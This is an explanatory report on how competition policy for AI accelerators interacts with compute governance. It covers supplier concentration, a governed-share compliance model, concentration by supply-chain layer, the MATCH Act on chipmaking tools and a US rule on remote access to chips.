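# AI chip competition policy and compute governance that relies on few suppliers

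## The AI chip market, competition policy and compute governance

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built or adapted to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw video-game images and which suit AI because they do many calculations at once. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware that supplies its computing power ("compute"). Competition policy is the set of legal tools governments use to keep markets open to rival firms, and industrial policy is the spending they use to build up industries they want.

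Governments now use all of these on the same small industry. The American company Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and many governments would like it to have stronger rivals. Yet many plans for controlling who can train and run powerful AI assume that governments will deal with only a handful of chip suppliers. A measure that serves one aim can therefore damage the other.

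### From design to data centre

Chip designers develop accelerators and pay other companies to make them. The work takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, and designers release a new generation every year or two. Nvidia leads, with AMD as its closest rival in GPUs. Part of Nvidia's lead comes from its software. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, describes CUDA, the programming environment Nvidia built around its GPUs, as in essence the industry standard. A customer who switches to another company's chips may therefore have to change tools as well.

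Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, at first for their own use. When Jackson and Hogg wrote, outside customers could typically use these chips only by renting time on them in the designer's cloud. Google has since begun to sell its chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), outside its cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026), and its clients include Apple, Meta and Oracle. This matters for compute governance because sold chips, unlike rented ones, may leave Google's buildings. Google is a challenger in the sense that it is trying to take accelerator sales from the dominant supplier, although Martin (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*, already describes Google and Amazon as dominant alongside Nvidia and looks for contenders among firms such as Microsoft and the much smaller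 Axelera AI.

Engineers lay out, simulate and check the design in specialised software, most of which comes from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Those companies work from development kits that the factories release, so that the factories can manufacture the design.

Chip manufacturing depends on lithography, the process of making circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but theirs aren't precise enough for these chips. ASML's customers include foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. One foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the world's accelerators, including those designed by Nvidia's rivals. Samsung and Intel, the only other firms with advanced factories, trail TSMC.

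Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Three companies supply it: SK Hynix, which leads the market, Samsung and Micron. In packaging, a manufacturer cuts the chips from the wafer, mounts and encloses them, and tests the result. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor package chips for much of the industry, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package accelerators themselves.

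The packaged accelerators then go into servers, and the servers into racks, with networking equipment to connect them. Nvidia also sells complete eight-chip systems, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, a leading maker of the links between machines in a data centre. The chain ends at the data centres, where three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold most of the market. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda, are the newer alternative, and their main business is renting out AI accelerators. Not all of them are independent of Nvidia, which has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

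Any of these steps might serve as a control point, a point in the supply chain where a government can impose and enforce a rule on everything that passes through. But the steps are in different countries. The Dutch government has authority over ASML and the Taiwanese government over TSMC, while the US government can most easily give orders to Nvidia.

### What compute governance relies on

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, so a government that wants to influence the model has to influence at least one of these inputs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power is the easiest to influence because the hardware is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain.

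Large installations are detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of linked accelerators, which draw a lot of electricity. By the paper's calculation, one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. However, an operator could put a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding a data centre does not tell an inspector which models its owner runs there.

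Hardware is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and because two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Information is different because anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four properties. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has measurable specifications, such as operations per second and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. A rule can therefore set a numerical threshold, which would be much harder for talent.

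These three properties follow largely from the fact that accelerators are physical objects which developers need in great numbers, whereas concentration is a feature of the market. Sastry and colleagues treat it as a factor that strengthens the other three. If one company designs most accelerators, its sales records show where most of them went first, and nobody has to search satellite pictures. If a banned buyer has only one possible seller, one refusal shuts that buyer out. A short list of products also makes counting easier. Concentration on this scale does not go away quickly, because ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop and a new supplier cannot appear within months of a ban. Sastry and colleagues concede that the structure of the supply chain could change over time and that governability might change with it. Competition policy is one possible cause of such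 a change.

Governments already practise some compute governance. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later. Researchers have proposed going further, with an international register of chips, reporting duties for cloud companies, and hardware governance features. These features are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that let an outside party verify or limit where or how the chip is used. One example is location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is authorised to be.

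### The tools of competition and industrial policy

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, protects the process of competition. It sets no target for the number of firms, and Jackson and Hogg point out that a high market share may simply be the reward for inventing something better. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, divides the law into four parts: merger control, cases against abuse of a dominant position, bans on anti-competitive agreements, and limits on state aid that unfairly favours particular firms.

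In merger review, an authority assesses whether a proposed deal would create or strengthen a dominant company, then approves it, approves it subject to remedies, or blocks it. Since chip companies sell worldwide, a large deal needs clearance in several jurisdictions, and one refusal is usually enough to stop it. For example, when Nvidia tried to buy Arm for 40 billion dollars, authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade its competitors' access to Arm's processor designs, which much of the industry licenses. Nvidia offered commitments to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found them inadequate, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022.

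A case against abuse of dominance concerns what a company does with a position it already has. The authority defines a market, shows that the company is dominant in it, and then shows that the company shuts rivals out, for example by refusing to supply them, tying one product to another, or offering rebates on condition of loyalty. Rebates lower the customer's price but can still shut out a rival, as an example with invented numbers shows. A server maker needs 100 chips and must buy at least 80 from the dominant firm, because the challenger cannot yet supply more than 20. The dominant firm charges 100 dollars a chip, or 90 if the customer buys all 100 from it. Buying all 100 there costs 9,000 dollars. Buying only 80 costs 8,000, which leaves 1,000 dollars for the other 20 chips, so the challenger has to sell at 50 dollars to match a rival whose own price is 90. The European Commission fined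 Intel 1.06 billion euros in 2009 over similar rebates, which it said had shut out AMD. Intel appealed, and the courts finally rejected the finding on rebates in 2024, 15 years after the fine, in an industry that replaces its products every year or two.

When an authority finds a problem, it can choose among several remedies. A structural remedy separates part of a business so that it competes on its own. An access remedy obliges the company to let competitors use a key input, such as a technology or a manufacturing facility. A behavioural remedy is a promise about future conduct, and authorities generally like it least because someone has to keep monitoring it. China nonetheless relied on behavioural remedies when it cleared Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, requiring Nvidia to keep supplying customers on fair terms and to keep its products compatible with those of other firms.

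Governments want challengers in AI chips because they hope for lower prices, a supply that does not depend on one company, faster innovation and a national capability of their own. Industrial policy can support chipmakers with public money through grants, equity stakes or purchases. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside 52 billion dollars for semiconductor manufacturing and research, and in 2025 the US government agreed to buy about a tenth of Intel. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Department of Defense and NASA were among the first large buyers of integrated circuits, and their orders let firms such as Fairchild and Texas Instruments scale up production.

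### One export rule and six companies

Suppose one company designs every accelerator a country exports. The government requires the designer to vet the buyer and build in location verification before any accelerator leaves the country. To enforce this, it negotiates with one legal department, its engineers examine one family of firmware, and its auditors read one set of sales records. To increase competition, the government also subsidises five new chip designers, and within a few years each has 6 percent of sales. It then has to get six companies to apply the rule, and five of them are young, short of money and desperate for customers.

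The governed share is the fraction of accelerators sold whose supplier applies the required rule or feature. If only the old supplier complies, the governed share drops from 100 percent to 70. If four of the five newcomers comply as well, it is 94 percent. That may still be much less effective than 100 percent, because the buyers whom the rule is meant to stop will look for the one supplier that doesn't comply, and 6 percent of a very large market could be enough for them.

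The control can also harm competition. Each newcomer has to pay for the feature and the compliance staff out of much smaller sales than the incumbent's. Jackson and Hogg warn that rigid rules raise barriers for small firms and that the largest companies cope best with complex regulation, partly because they helped write it. A government that demands full compliance from the first day could offset part of the benefit of its own subsidy. The severity of these problems depends on details missing from the example, above all whether the six designers still share one foundry, where a single rule would reach them all.

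Researchers saw early that competition policy and compute governance would overlap. In Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua noted that antitrust scholars had studied data, online platforms and advertising but neglected computing hardware, where concentration was remarkable. Their case for enforcement rests on much the same facts as the case for compute governance. Hardware is physical and countable, so an authority can detect a breach more easily, and it can split up data centres more easily than talent. However, competition regulators would like the market to be less concentrated, while compute regulators benefit from its current concentration. Belfield and Hua also considered an obvious compromise, in which chip companies agree among themselves on security features for accelerators. They wrote that such an agreement need not break competition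 law, but that a badly structured one could exclude new entrants.

Sastry and colleagues note in a footnote to their passage on concentration that competition authorities had been exploring ways to increase competition in these markets, citing work by the British and American agencies. Attention has grown slowly since. Jackson and Hogg wrote in November 2025 that there had still been little discussion of competition policy and AI hardware together, and that no authority had completed an enforcement action directly about the AI infrastructure supply chain, although several were investigating chip designers.

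A government that wants both more suppliers and a working control can impose the duty in two ways. It can set a subsidy condition, which a company accepts in return for public money or a public purchase, or a market-access condition, which a product must meet before anyone may sell, export or import it. In the example, the government could write location verification into the five grant agreements as a subsidy condition. This would bind the newcomers for as long as the agreements run, and a company that breached it would usually lose the money or have to repay it. It would not bind the sixth company, which took no grant. That gap is large if the sixth company resembles Nvidia, whose gross margins exceed 70 percent and which can comfortably refuse a conditional subsidy.

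An export rule that required location verification in every accelerator would be a market-access condition. It would bind all six companies whether or not they wanted public money, and any that didn't comply would lose the sale. But the rule would not fund the engineering, so the cost per chip would be highest for the companies that sell the fewest. A government can combine the rule with funding, for instance by paying the newcomers to develop the feature before the rule takes effect.

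## How far control of computing power depends on having few chip suppliers

The example of the six companies rests on the assumption that a government can control one supplier more easily than six. Specialists disagree about this. Sastry and colleagues consider having few suppliers an advantage of governing AI through its hardware. Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank that studies the social effects of AI, see it as a source of harm. Others care less about how many suppliers there are than about which government can give them orders.

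### Fewer firms to persuade, inspect and sanction

Each supplier requires its own negotiations, inspections and audits. If one supplier has most of the market, a single agreement with it affects most of the chips sold.

A large incumbent may also be easier to deter. A company with billions of dollars of exports is unlikely to risk its export licence for one illegal order, whereas a young company about to run out of money might. But the government has to be able to carry out its threat to suspend a supplier. If it suspends one of six designers, customers can buy from the other five, but if there is only one large supplier, that supplier knows that suspending it would stop the expansion of the country's own data centres.

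Control also depends on high entry barriers. A buyer refused by every existing supplier could in theory set up a new one, but this is extremely expensive. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West (2023) put the cost of a new chip factory at more than 20 billion dollars, up from about 7 billion in 2017. Their figures indicate that the barriers were rising, with manufacturing costs growing by 11 percent a year and design costs by 24 percent, while the semiconductor market grew by only 7 percent.

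These barriers will stop a criminal group or an ordinary company, but perhaps not a large state. Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting Chinese access to AI chips strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. They think building one would be incredibly challenging, but that the effort could eventually produce a wholly separate chain. The barriers also differ between steps in the supply chain. A government can subsidise new chip designers without adding any factories, so more competition in design does not by itself give an evader somewhere to have chips made.

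In a market with many chip suppliers, large clusters would still draw a lot of electricity and inspectors could still count chips. Vipra, a critic of concentration, said in Politico's *Trust busters come for AI's building blocks* that compute seemed "a more concrete input to regulate" than data. Control would therefore be possible without concentration, though having few suppliers reduces the regulator's work and closes off alternatives.

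### What a dominant supplier can do with its position

The case for few suppliers assumes that the dominant one will cooperate. Vipra and Myers West give several reasons to doubt this, including secrecy. When they tried to find out who had Nvidia's H100, then its leading accelerator, they had to piece together a list from public evidence because companies treated the answer as a competitive secret. A complete set of sales records held by one company is very useful to a regulator, but only if the regulator can compel the company to hand it over.

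A company can withhold information for a long time. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, gives the example of DuPont, which put off liability for more than 30 years after contaminating the water near its West Virginia factory, partly by using trade secret law to withhold information. A regulator with several suppliers can at least compare their accounts. If five chip designers say that location verification costs a few dollars a chip and a sixth says that it is impossible, the regulator has reason to question the sixth.

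Vipra and Myers West also point out that chip suppliers can favor some customers over others. TSMC can decide whose chips to make first, and Nvidia gave the neocloud CoreWeave early access to the H100 in November 2022 and invested in it soon afterwards. A government that counts on a dominant supplier to refuse banned buyers relies on this same power to choose customers, which the company will otherwise use for its own purposes.

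Relying on few suppliers also risks creating a single point of failure. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, worry that a pandemic, a storm or a war could shut down a foundry that both military and civilian infrastructure depend on. Controls on computing power can fail in a similar way. If most accelerators use one company's firmware, anyone who finds a flaw in its location verification can defeat the check on most of them.

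Zingales makes the broadest argument, about firms in general. He thinks market power gives a company both the ability and the need to acquire political power. It is able to partly because it has money and partly because it is likely to survive, since an official will believe a hint of a future job only from a company that seems likely to last. It needs to because a company with large profits has more to fear from hostile politicians. If the company then uses its influence to keep competitors out, its profits grow and the process repeats. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

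There is some evidence of a link between market power and political power. Zingales cites a finding by Lambert that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) gives more direct evidence from American mergers. Using two different statistical designs, it found large and lasting increases in lobbying by firms and their trade associations after mergers. A likely reason is that rival firms can leave the cost of lobbying to one another, while a merged firm keeps more of the benefit. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

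Five new chip designers would not necessarily reduce lobbying. Cowgill and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that in theory a merger could either increase or decrease political activity, and they studied mergers, not new firms entering with public money. Companies that rely on subsidies have their own reasons to lobby, and six designers that dislike the same rule can fight it through one trade association. Zingales says that the circle between economic and political power depends on factors outside the market, such as independent courts, the media and campaign finance law.

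In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that existing compute providers did not seem to use their power for political or ideological purposes, but might in future. The first claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia's chief executive has complained about export controls to President Trump, whose government relaxed the controls, as Kirkwood (2025) recounts in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*. Kirkwood also asks whether countries that depend on Nvidia for their AI plans will drop their antitrust investigations of it. The same dependence could make them reluctant to enforce a hardware rule.

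### Whose orders the suppliers must follow

A third view comes from the study of economic statecraft, the use of trade and finance as tools of foreign policy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state with jurisdiction over the central points of an economic network can deny its adversaries access and gather information from what passes through. Compute governance needs much the same two powers, and neither depends on there being only one company, since a single American export rule binds ten chip designers if all of them are subject to American law.

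Production can be spread across many firms but concentrated in a few countries, as Akimitsu's figures for leading AI models show. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. It reaches 10,000 when one participant has the whole market, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The index by developer is around 500, equivalent to 20 equal firms, which an antitrust lawyer would consider competitive. The index by country was about 5,500 in the first months of 2026, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries, with most models coming from the United States and China. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models.

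Akimitsu worries mostly about countries depending on suppliers they cannot govern. He argues that the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain are in foreign or state hands, where antitrust cannot reach them. Having few suppliers does not guarantee that a government can control them, as ASML shows. Vipra and Myers West describe Dutch controls that require ASML to get government approval before maintaining or repairing certain machines in China. The US government therefore benefits from ASML's monopoly only as far as the Dutch government agrees with it.

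Whether a government can bind chip suppliers to a rule depends more on jurisdiction than on the number of suppliers. One supplier outside its jurisdiction is worse for control than ten inside it. But the government would still have to inspect each of the ten, and it may choose not to use its authority, as when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds.

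### Governed share when challengers grow

A simple model combines these considerations. Write $s_i$ for supplier *i*'s share of the accelerators sold and $c_i$ for its compliance rate, meaning the fraction of its sales on which it properly applies the rule. The governed share is then

$$G = \sum_i s_i c_i.$$

The only sourced input below is an analyst estimate, reported by Akimitsu, that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators. The other market shares and all the compliance rates are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves.

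| Assumed market | Leader's compliance | Others' compliance | Governed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 86%, others 14% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.887 |
| Leader 50%, five challengers with 10% each | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Leader 50%, five challengers with 10% each | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| The same, but one challenger is beyond the government's reach | 0.95 | 0.9 for four, 0 for one | 0.835 |

If the leading supplier has 86 percent of the market and a compliance rate of 0.95, and the small firms that supply the rest have a rate of 0.5, the governed share is 0.887. If the leader shrinks to half the market and five challengers with a compliance rate of 0.5 supply the other half, the governed share drops to 0.725. People who value concentration worry about this dilution. But if a duty common to all suppliers raises the challengers' compliance to 0.9, the governed share is 0.925, which is higher than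 in the concentrated market. The challengers need a rate of only about 0.82 to make up for the leader's lost share. The HHI is 3,000 whether the five challengers comply at 0.5 or 0.9, so a government cannot use it to distinguish the two cases.

The 86 percent figure is uncertain. The Hindustan Times estimate that Nvidia supplies three-fifths of AI computing power measures something different. But if the leader's share were only 60 percent, the governed share in the first row would be 0.77. The governed share depends more on what smaller suppliers do when the market is less concentrated.

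A government might bring young companies up to 0.9 through licensing. Sitaraman and Narechania describe this approach, which American law already uses for airlines and nuclear power plants. A firm has to satisfy the regulator before it enters the business, so the duty applies from its first sale. But licensing limits entry almost by definition, so an expensive or slow licence could keep the challengers out.

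The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a dominant supplier's political influence could matter. If a leader with 86 percent of the market uses its influence to weaken enforcement, and its own compliance then falls below about 0.76, the governed share is lower than in the five-challenger market where the challengers comply only half the time. Lobbying can also do damage that the model misses. A company that persuades the government to relax a rule can comply perfectly with what remains, and the governed share measures only how widely suppliers apply a rule, not whether the rule is any good.

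The governed share is also an average, so it hides the danger of a single point of failure. The leader's 0.95 could stand for a 5 percent chance that its control fails completely, for example because someone steals the key that signs its firmware. Such a failure would cut the governed share to 0.07 in the concentrated market and to 0.45 in the market with five challengers at 0.9. The failure would still be serious in the second market, but the government would keep oversight of almost half the chips.

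### When an evader needs only one supplier

When a banned buyer looks for the one supplier that doesn't comply, control depends on the chance that every supplier complies, not on the governed share. If each of *n* suppliers has a 0.95 chance of complying completely, and their failures are independent, the chance that all comply is $0.95^n$. That is 0.95 for one supplier, 0.857 for three and 0.599 for ten. To get ten suppliers back to 0.95, the government would have to raise each one's chance to about 0.995.

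This 0.95 is again an assumption, but it means something different here than in the governed-share model, where a leader at 0.95 fails on one sale in twenty. If the market were ten million chips a year and the leader had 86 percent of it, that failure rate would let 430,000 chips through each year, far more than an evader needs for a large cluster. So one supplier is safer than ten in the weakest-link case only if its compliance is nearly complete.

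The governed share is the better guide for bulk monitoring. If a government wants to estimate how much computing power each country has, or to notice most of the very large training clusters, a gap of a few percent in coverage makes the results only slightly worse. The weakest-link model is more suitable when a government is trying to deny computing power to a determined buyer, such as a foreign military laboratory with money and patience.

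Most real cases fall somewhere between, because the buyer also needs enough chips. A non-complying company that makes 2,000 accelerators a year would not be much help in training a leading general-purpose model, but one with a tenth of the world market would. Some dangerous uses may need far less computing power. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing power of models like GPT-4. A tiny supplier, or old chips that no new rule covers, could be enough for a harmful model of that kind.

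The assumption that suppliers fail independently is often wrong, because suppliers that share a foundry, a firmware component or a regulator tend to comply or fail together. If ten suppliers always failed on the same occasions, the chance that all comply would be 0.95, the same as for one. This would make it harder for an evader to shop around for a supplier that doesn't comply, but it would bring back the single point of failure, since a flaw in a shared component would compromise all ten product lines.

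Compliance by some firms can also make cheating more attractive to another. When nine designers refuse a rich customer, the tenth gains more by accepting. If each of ten suppliers has a 0.95 chance of complying and no two ever fail at the same time, the chance that all ten comply is only 0.5. Depending on how much their failures overlap, that chance can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. A government can raise it by making the suppliers rely on a common check, provided that the check is secure.

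### Whether a monopolist's restraint helps

Economists object to monopoly largely because a monopolist sells less and charges more than competing firms would. Sitaraman and Narechania list high prices for chip design and manufacturing among the harms of concentration in AI. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks attached to the G20, attributes at least part of the high cost of compute to concentration. However, someone who wants AI development to slow down might see fewer and more expensive chips as a benefit. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as a possible use of compute policy, and a monopolist that sold fewer chips could slow progress without such a policy.

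In an example with invented numbers, an accelerator chip costs 20,000 dollars to make. Buyers would take 80,000 chips at that price, and 1,000 fewer for every 1,000 dollars added. Competing sellers drive the price down to cost and sell all 80,000 chips. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging 60,000 dollars and selling 40,000 chips. If a monopoly foundry supplies a monopoly designer and each adds its own margin, sales fall to 20,000 chips. Akimitsu cites this last effect, which the economist Joseph Spengler described in 1950, as a reason to care about concentration at every step of the supply chain.

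Suppose the factories can make only 30,000 chips. Competing designers would sell all 30,000, and so would a single company that owned both design and manufacturing, because neither would gain by selling fewer. Breaking up the monopoly would therefore not increase supply. If the factories could make 60,000, capacity would still be short, since buyers would take 80,000 at cost. Competitors would sell all 60,000, but the monopolist would sell only 40,000. So a monopoly reduces supply during a capacity shortage unless capacity is below the quantity the monopolist would choose without the limit.

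In 2023 the market probably looked like the case with 30,000 chips. Vipra and Myers West describe a long waiting list for the H100, which only TSMC could make, and report that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware. When customers willing to pay the asking price still have to wait, the seller is probably supplying all it can. Under those conditions, Nvidia's dominance in design did little to limit the number of chips. Applying the argument to a later year requires capacity figures for that year.

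Companies also choose how much capacity to build. Over several years, a dominant foundry can restrict output by building fewer factories, and new chip designers can increase it by placing orders with Samsung or Intel. The restraint on output could then return or disappear as new plants open.

Even when a monopolist restricts supply, it has no reason to withhold chips from the dangerous buyers. High prices favour the richest customers, who are also the most likely to train the most powerful models. Nvidia also does not seem to have rationed the H100 the way a regulator trying to slow risky development would have. Observers cited by Vipra and Myers West thought that it favoured smaller cloud firms over Amazon, Google and Microsoft because those three were designing rival chips.

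The effect of competition on output still matters, because the governed share does not measure how many chips are ungoverned. In a market of ten million chips, a governed share of 0.887 leaves 1.13 million ungoverned. If competition raised the share to 0.925 but also increased sales to 15 million, about the same number, 1.125 million, would be ungoverned. A government that monitors chips in bulk would be better off, since it would see a larger part of the total, but one that wants to keep chips from a particular buyer would have gained almost nothing.

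## Finding the layer of the supply chain where control rests

The governed-share model included only chip designers, but a government could also impose its rule on foundries, packaging plants or data centres. So before judging a competition measure, the government has to know which layer its control depends on and whether the measure adds suppliers there.

### How concentrated each layer is

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) gives a rough comparison of market concentration. It adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so one large firm counts for more than several small ones with the same total share. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while five firms with a tenth each add 500 together. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same figure.

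High-bandwidth memory is a good example because only three companies make it. If they had 57, 22 and 21 percent of the market, the index would be 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, which is the figure Akimitsu reports. The market is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. The table gives his figures for July 2026, except for the accelerator index, which he doesn't provide. The one shown is the square of the 86 percent estimate.

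| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Accelerators | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,396 | At most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |

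These figures are uncertain. They come from a working paper by a single author, who took most of the chip data from market trackers such as TrendForce and Counterpoint Research and warns that these data change from quarter to quarter. His cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing capacity. The index also squares market shares, which magnifies errors. If the leading accelerator supplier had 60 percent of the market instead of 86, the index could be as low as 3,600.

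A high index doesn't prove market power either. Akimitsu notes that a firm with a large share may be unable to raise prices if rivals can enter easily or its customers are powerful.

### What new designers leave unchanged

When the leader has 86 percent of the accelerator market, the index ranges from 7,396, if its rivals are all tiny, to 7,592, if it has only one. If the leader's share falls to 50 percent and five challengers have 10 percent each, the index falls to 3,000. But the packaging index stays at 8,100 as long as the six designers together still send 90 percent of their work to TSMC, and the lithography index stays at about 10,000 because the foundries still buy their most advanced machines from ASML.

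A rule at the packaging layer would therefore work as well with six designers as with one. Such a rule could ban packaging any accelerator unless an inspector has certified that its design includes location verification. If TSMC packages 90 percent of accelerators and applies the ban properly to 95 percent of those, while all other packagers ignore it, the governed share is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, however many designers there are.

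New packaging plants would change this result. If TSMC's share fell to 60 percent and two newcomers took 20 percent each, the packaging index would drop to 4,400. The governed share would be 0.57 if the newcomers ignored the ban and 0.95 if they applied it as thoroughly as TSMC does. New foundries and packaging plants can therefore dilute the controls deeper in the chain, whereas new designers dilute only the control over designers. A government may still gain from new plants on its own territory, because its inspectors could visit them without Taiwan's permission.

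### What companies at each layer know and can enforce

A toolmaker such as ASML knows which factory has each of its machines. It can refuse to sell to a factory and stop repairing the machines already there. But it does not control which chips the factory makes, and the factory may be able to run its existing machines for years. A ban on tools is therefore a slow way to restrict AI, and it also affects many chips that are not used for AI.

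Companies that sell design software can act before a chip exists by refusing a licence to the designer. A foundry receives the finished design and knows how many wafers the designer has ordered. It can refuse to make a design that exceeds a performance limit, or to fill an order from a designer without government approval. But it usually does not know who will use the chips, because they go back to the designer and then to server makers, cloud companies and sometimes resellers.

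A packaging company can count finished accelerators, and memory suppliers can help check the count. If a designer reports one million accelerators with six memory stacks each but bought nine million stacks, an inspector has reason to ask about the other three million. Some may be spares or stock for next year. Still, the designer cannot hide a large production run simply by leaving it out of its own records.

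The designer controls the chip's firmware and the signing keys, the secret codes that mark firmware as genuine. It is best placed to add location verification, and it can also issue updates that change how chips behave after sale. Its sales records list the first buyer, who may resell the chips or rent them out.

A cloud provider knows its customers and can cut one off within minutes, but it has no control over chips that other companies own and run themselves. Cloud is also the least concentrated layer in the table, so a government has to supervise many operators, including neoclouds that may have opened only recently.

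The right layer depends on the government's goal. To stop a country from building its own advanced chip industry, the government needs the toolmakers. To know where exported chips are, it needs the designers, and a foundry can help by refusing designs that lack the required location feature. To stop a particular company from renting computing power abroad, it needs the data centres, and a subsidy for new chip designers would not add any companies at that layer.

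### The MATCH Act and chipmaking tools

American policy uses several layers at once. The main proposal for toolmakers is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in April 2026. It would build on Dutch restrictions. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the controls to the best deep-ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), the MATCH Act would cover most of the remaining machines.

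*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the Senate bill would first give the US government 150 days after enactment to seek comparable restrictions from its allies. The government could extend this period by up to 90 days. If the talks failed and further delay would materially harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself.

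The export control bill was not yet law in early December 2026, when Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump administration officials had commented on the export control bill's technical details but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

The bill's sponsors want to stop Chinese buyers from replacing American tools with foreign ones. If the United States alone restricts Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, a Chinese factory may be able to buy a similar machine from Tokyo Electron in Japan. American companies would then lose sales and the control would achieve little. A single supplier that doesn't comply creates the same problem, but here the supplier may be obeying its own government.

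Restricting repairs is almost as important as restricting sales, because a ban on new sales leaves existing machines running. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The Senate text would have required companies to get a licence to service machines at designated factories, and the policy would have been to refuse it. Eastland reported that negotiators had softened this, so companies would need American permission but would not face an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often the Commerce Department gives permission.

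Existing controls have made advanced production in China expensive without stopping it. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses deep-ultraviolet machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders cited in the same article think that only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. At those rates, SMIC needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. Extending the ban would also affect cars and consumer electronics, which use 28-nanometre chips, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of those chips.

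Opponents argue that the ban would weaken the control point. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the ban would speed up China's development of competing technology. He has an obvious interest, because ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. But his concern has some independent support. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

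It is unclear how much of that rise export controls caused, since Chinese firms might have gained sales anyway. The rise also covers chipmaking tools in general, and ASML still has no rival in extreme-ultraviolet lithography. However, if local firms already have more than a quarter of the market, even perfect compliance by every foreign toolmaker would cover less than three-quarters of the tools sold in China. The Dutch government opposes the bill, and its foreign minister said in November 2026 that he was trying to stop it from passing.

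### The remote-access rule for data centres

Controls on shipping chips to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

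The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addressed this in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to the official notice, the rule was published on 19 November 2026 and took effect the same day. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms the effective date.

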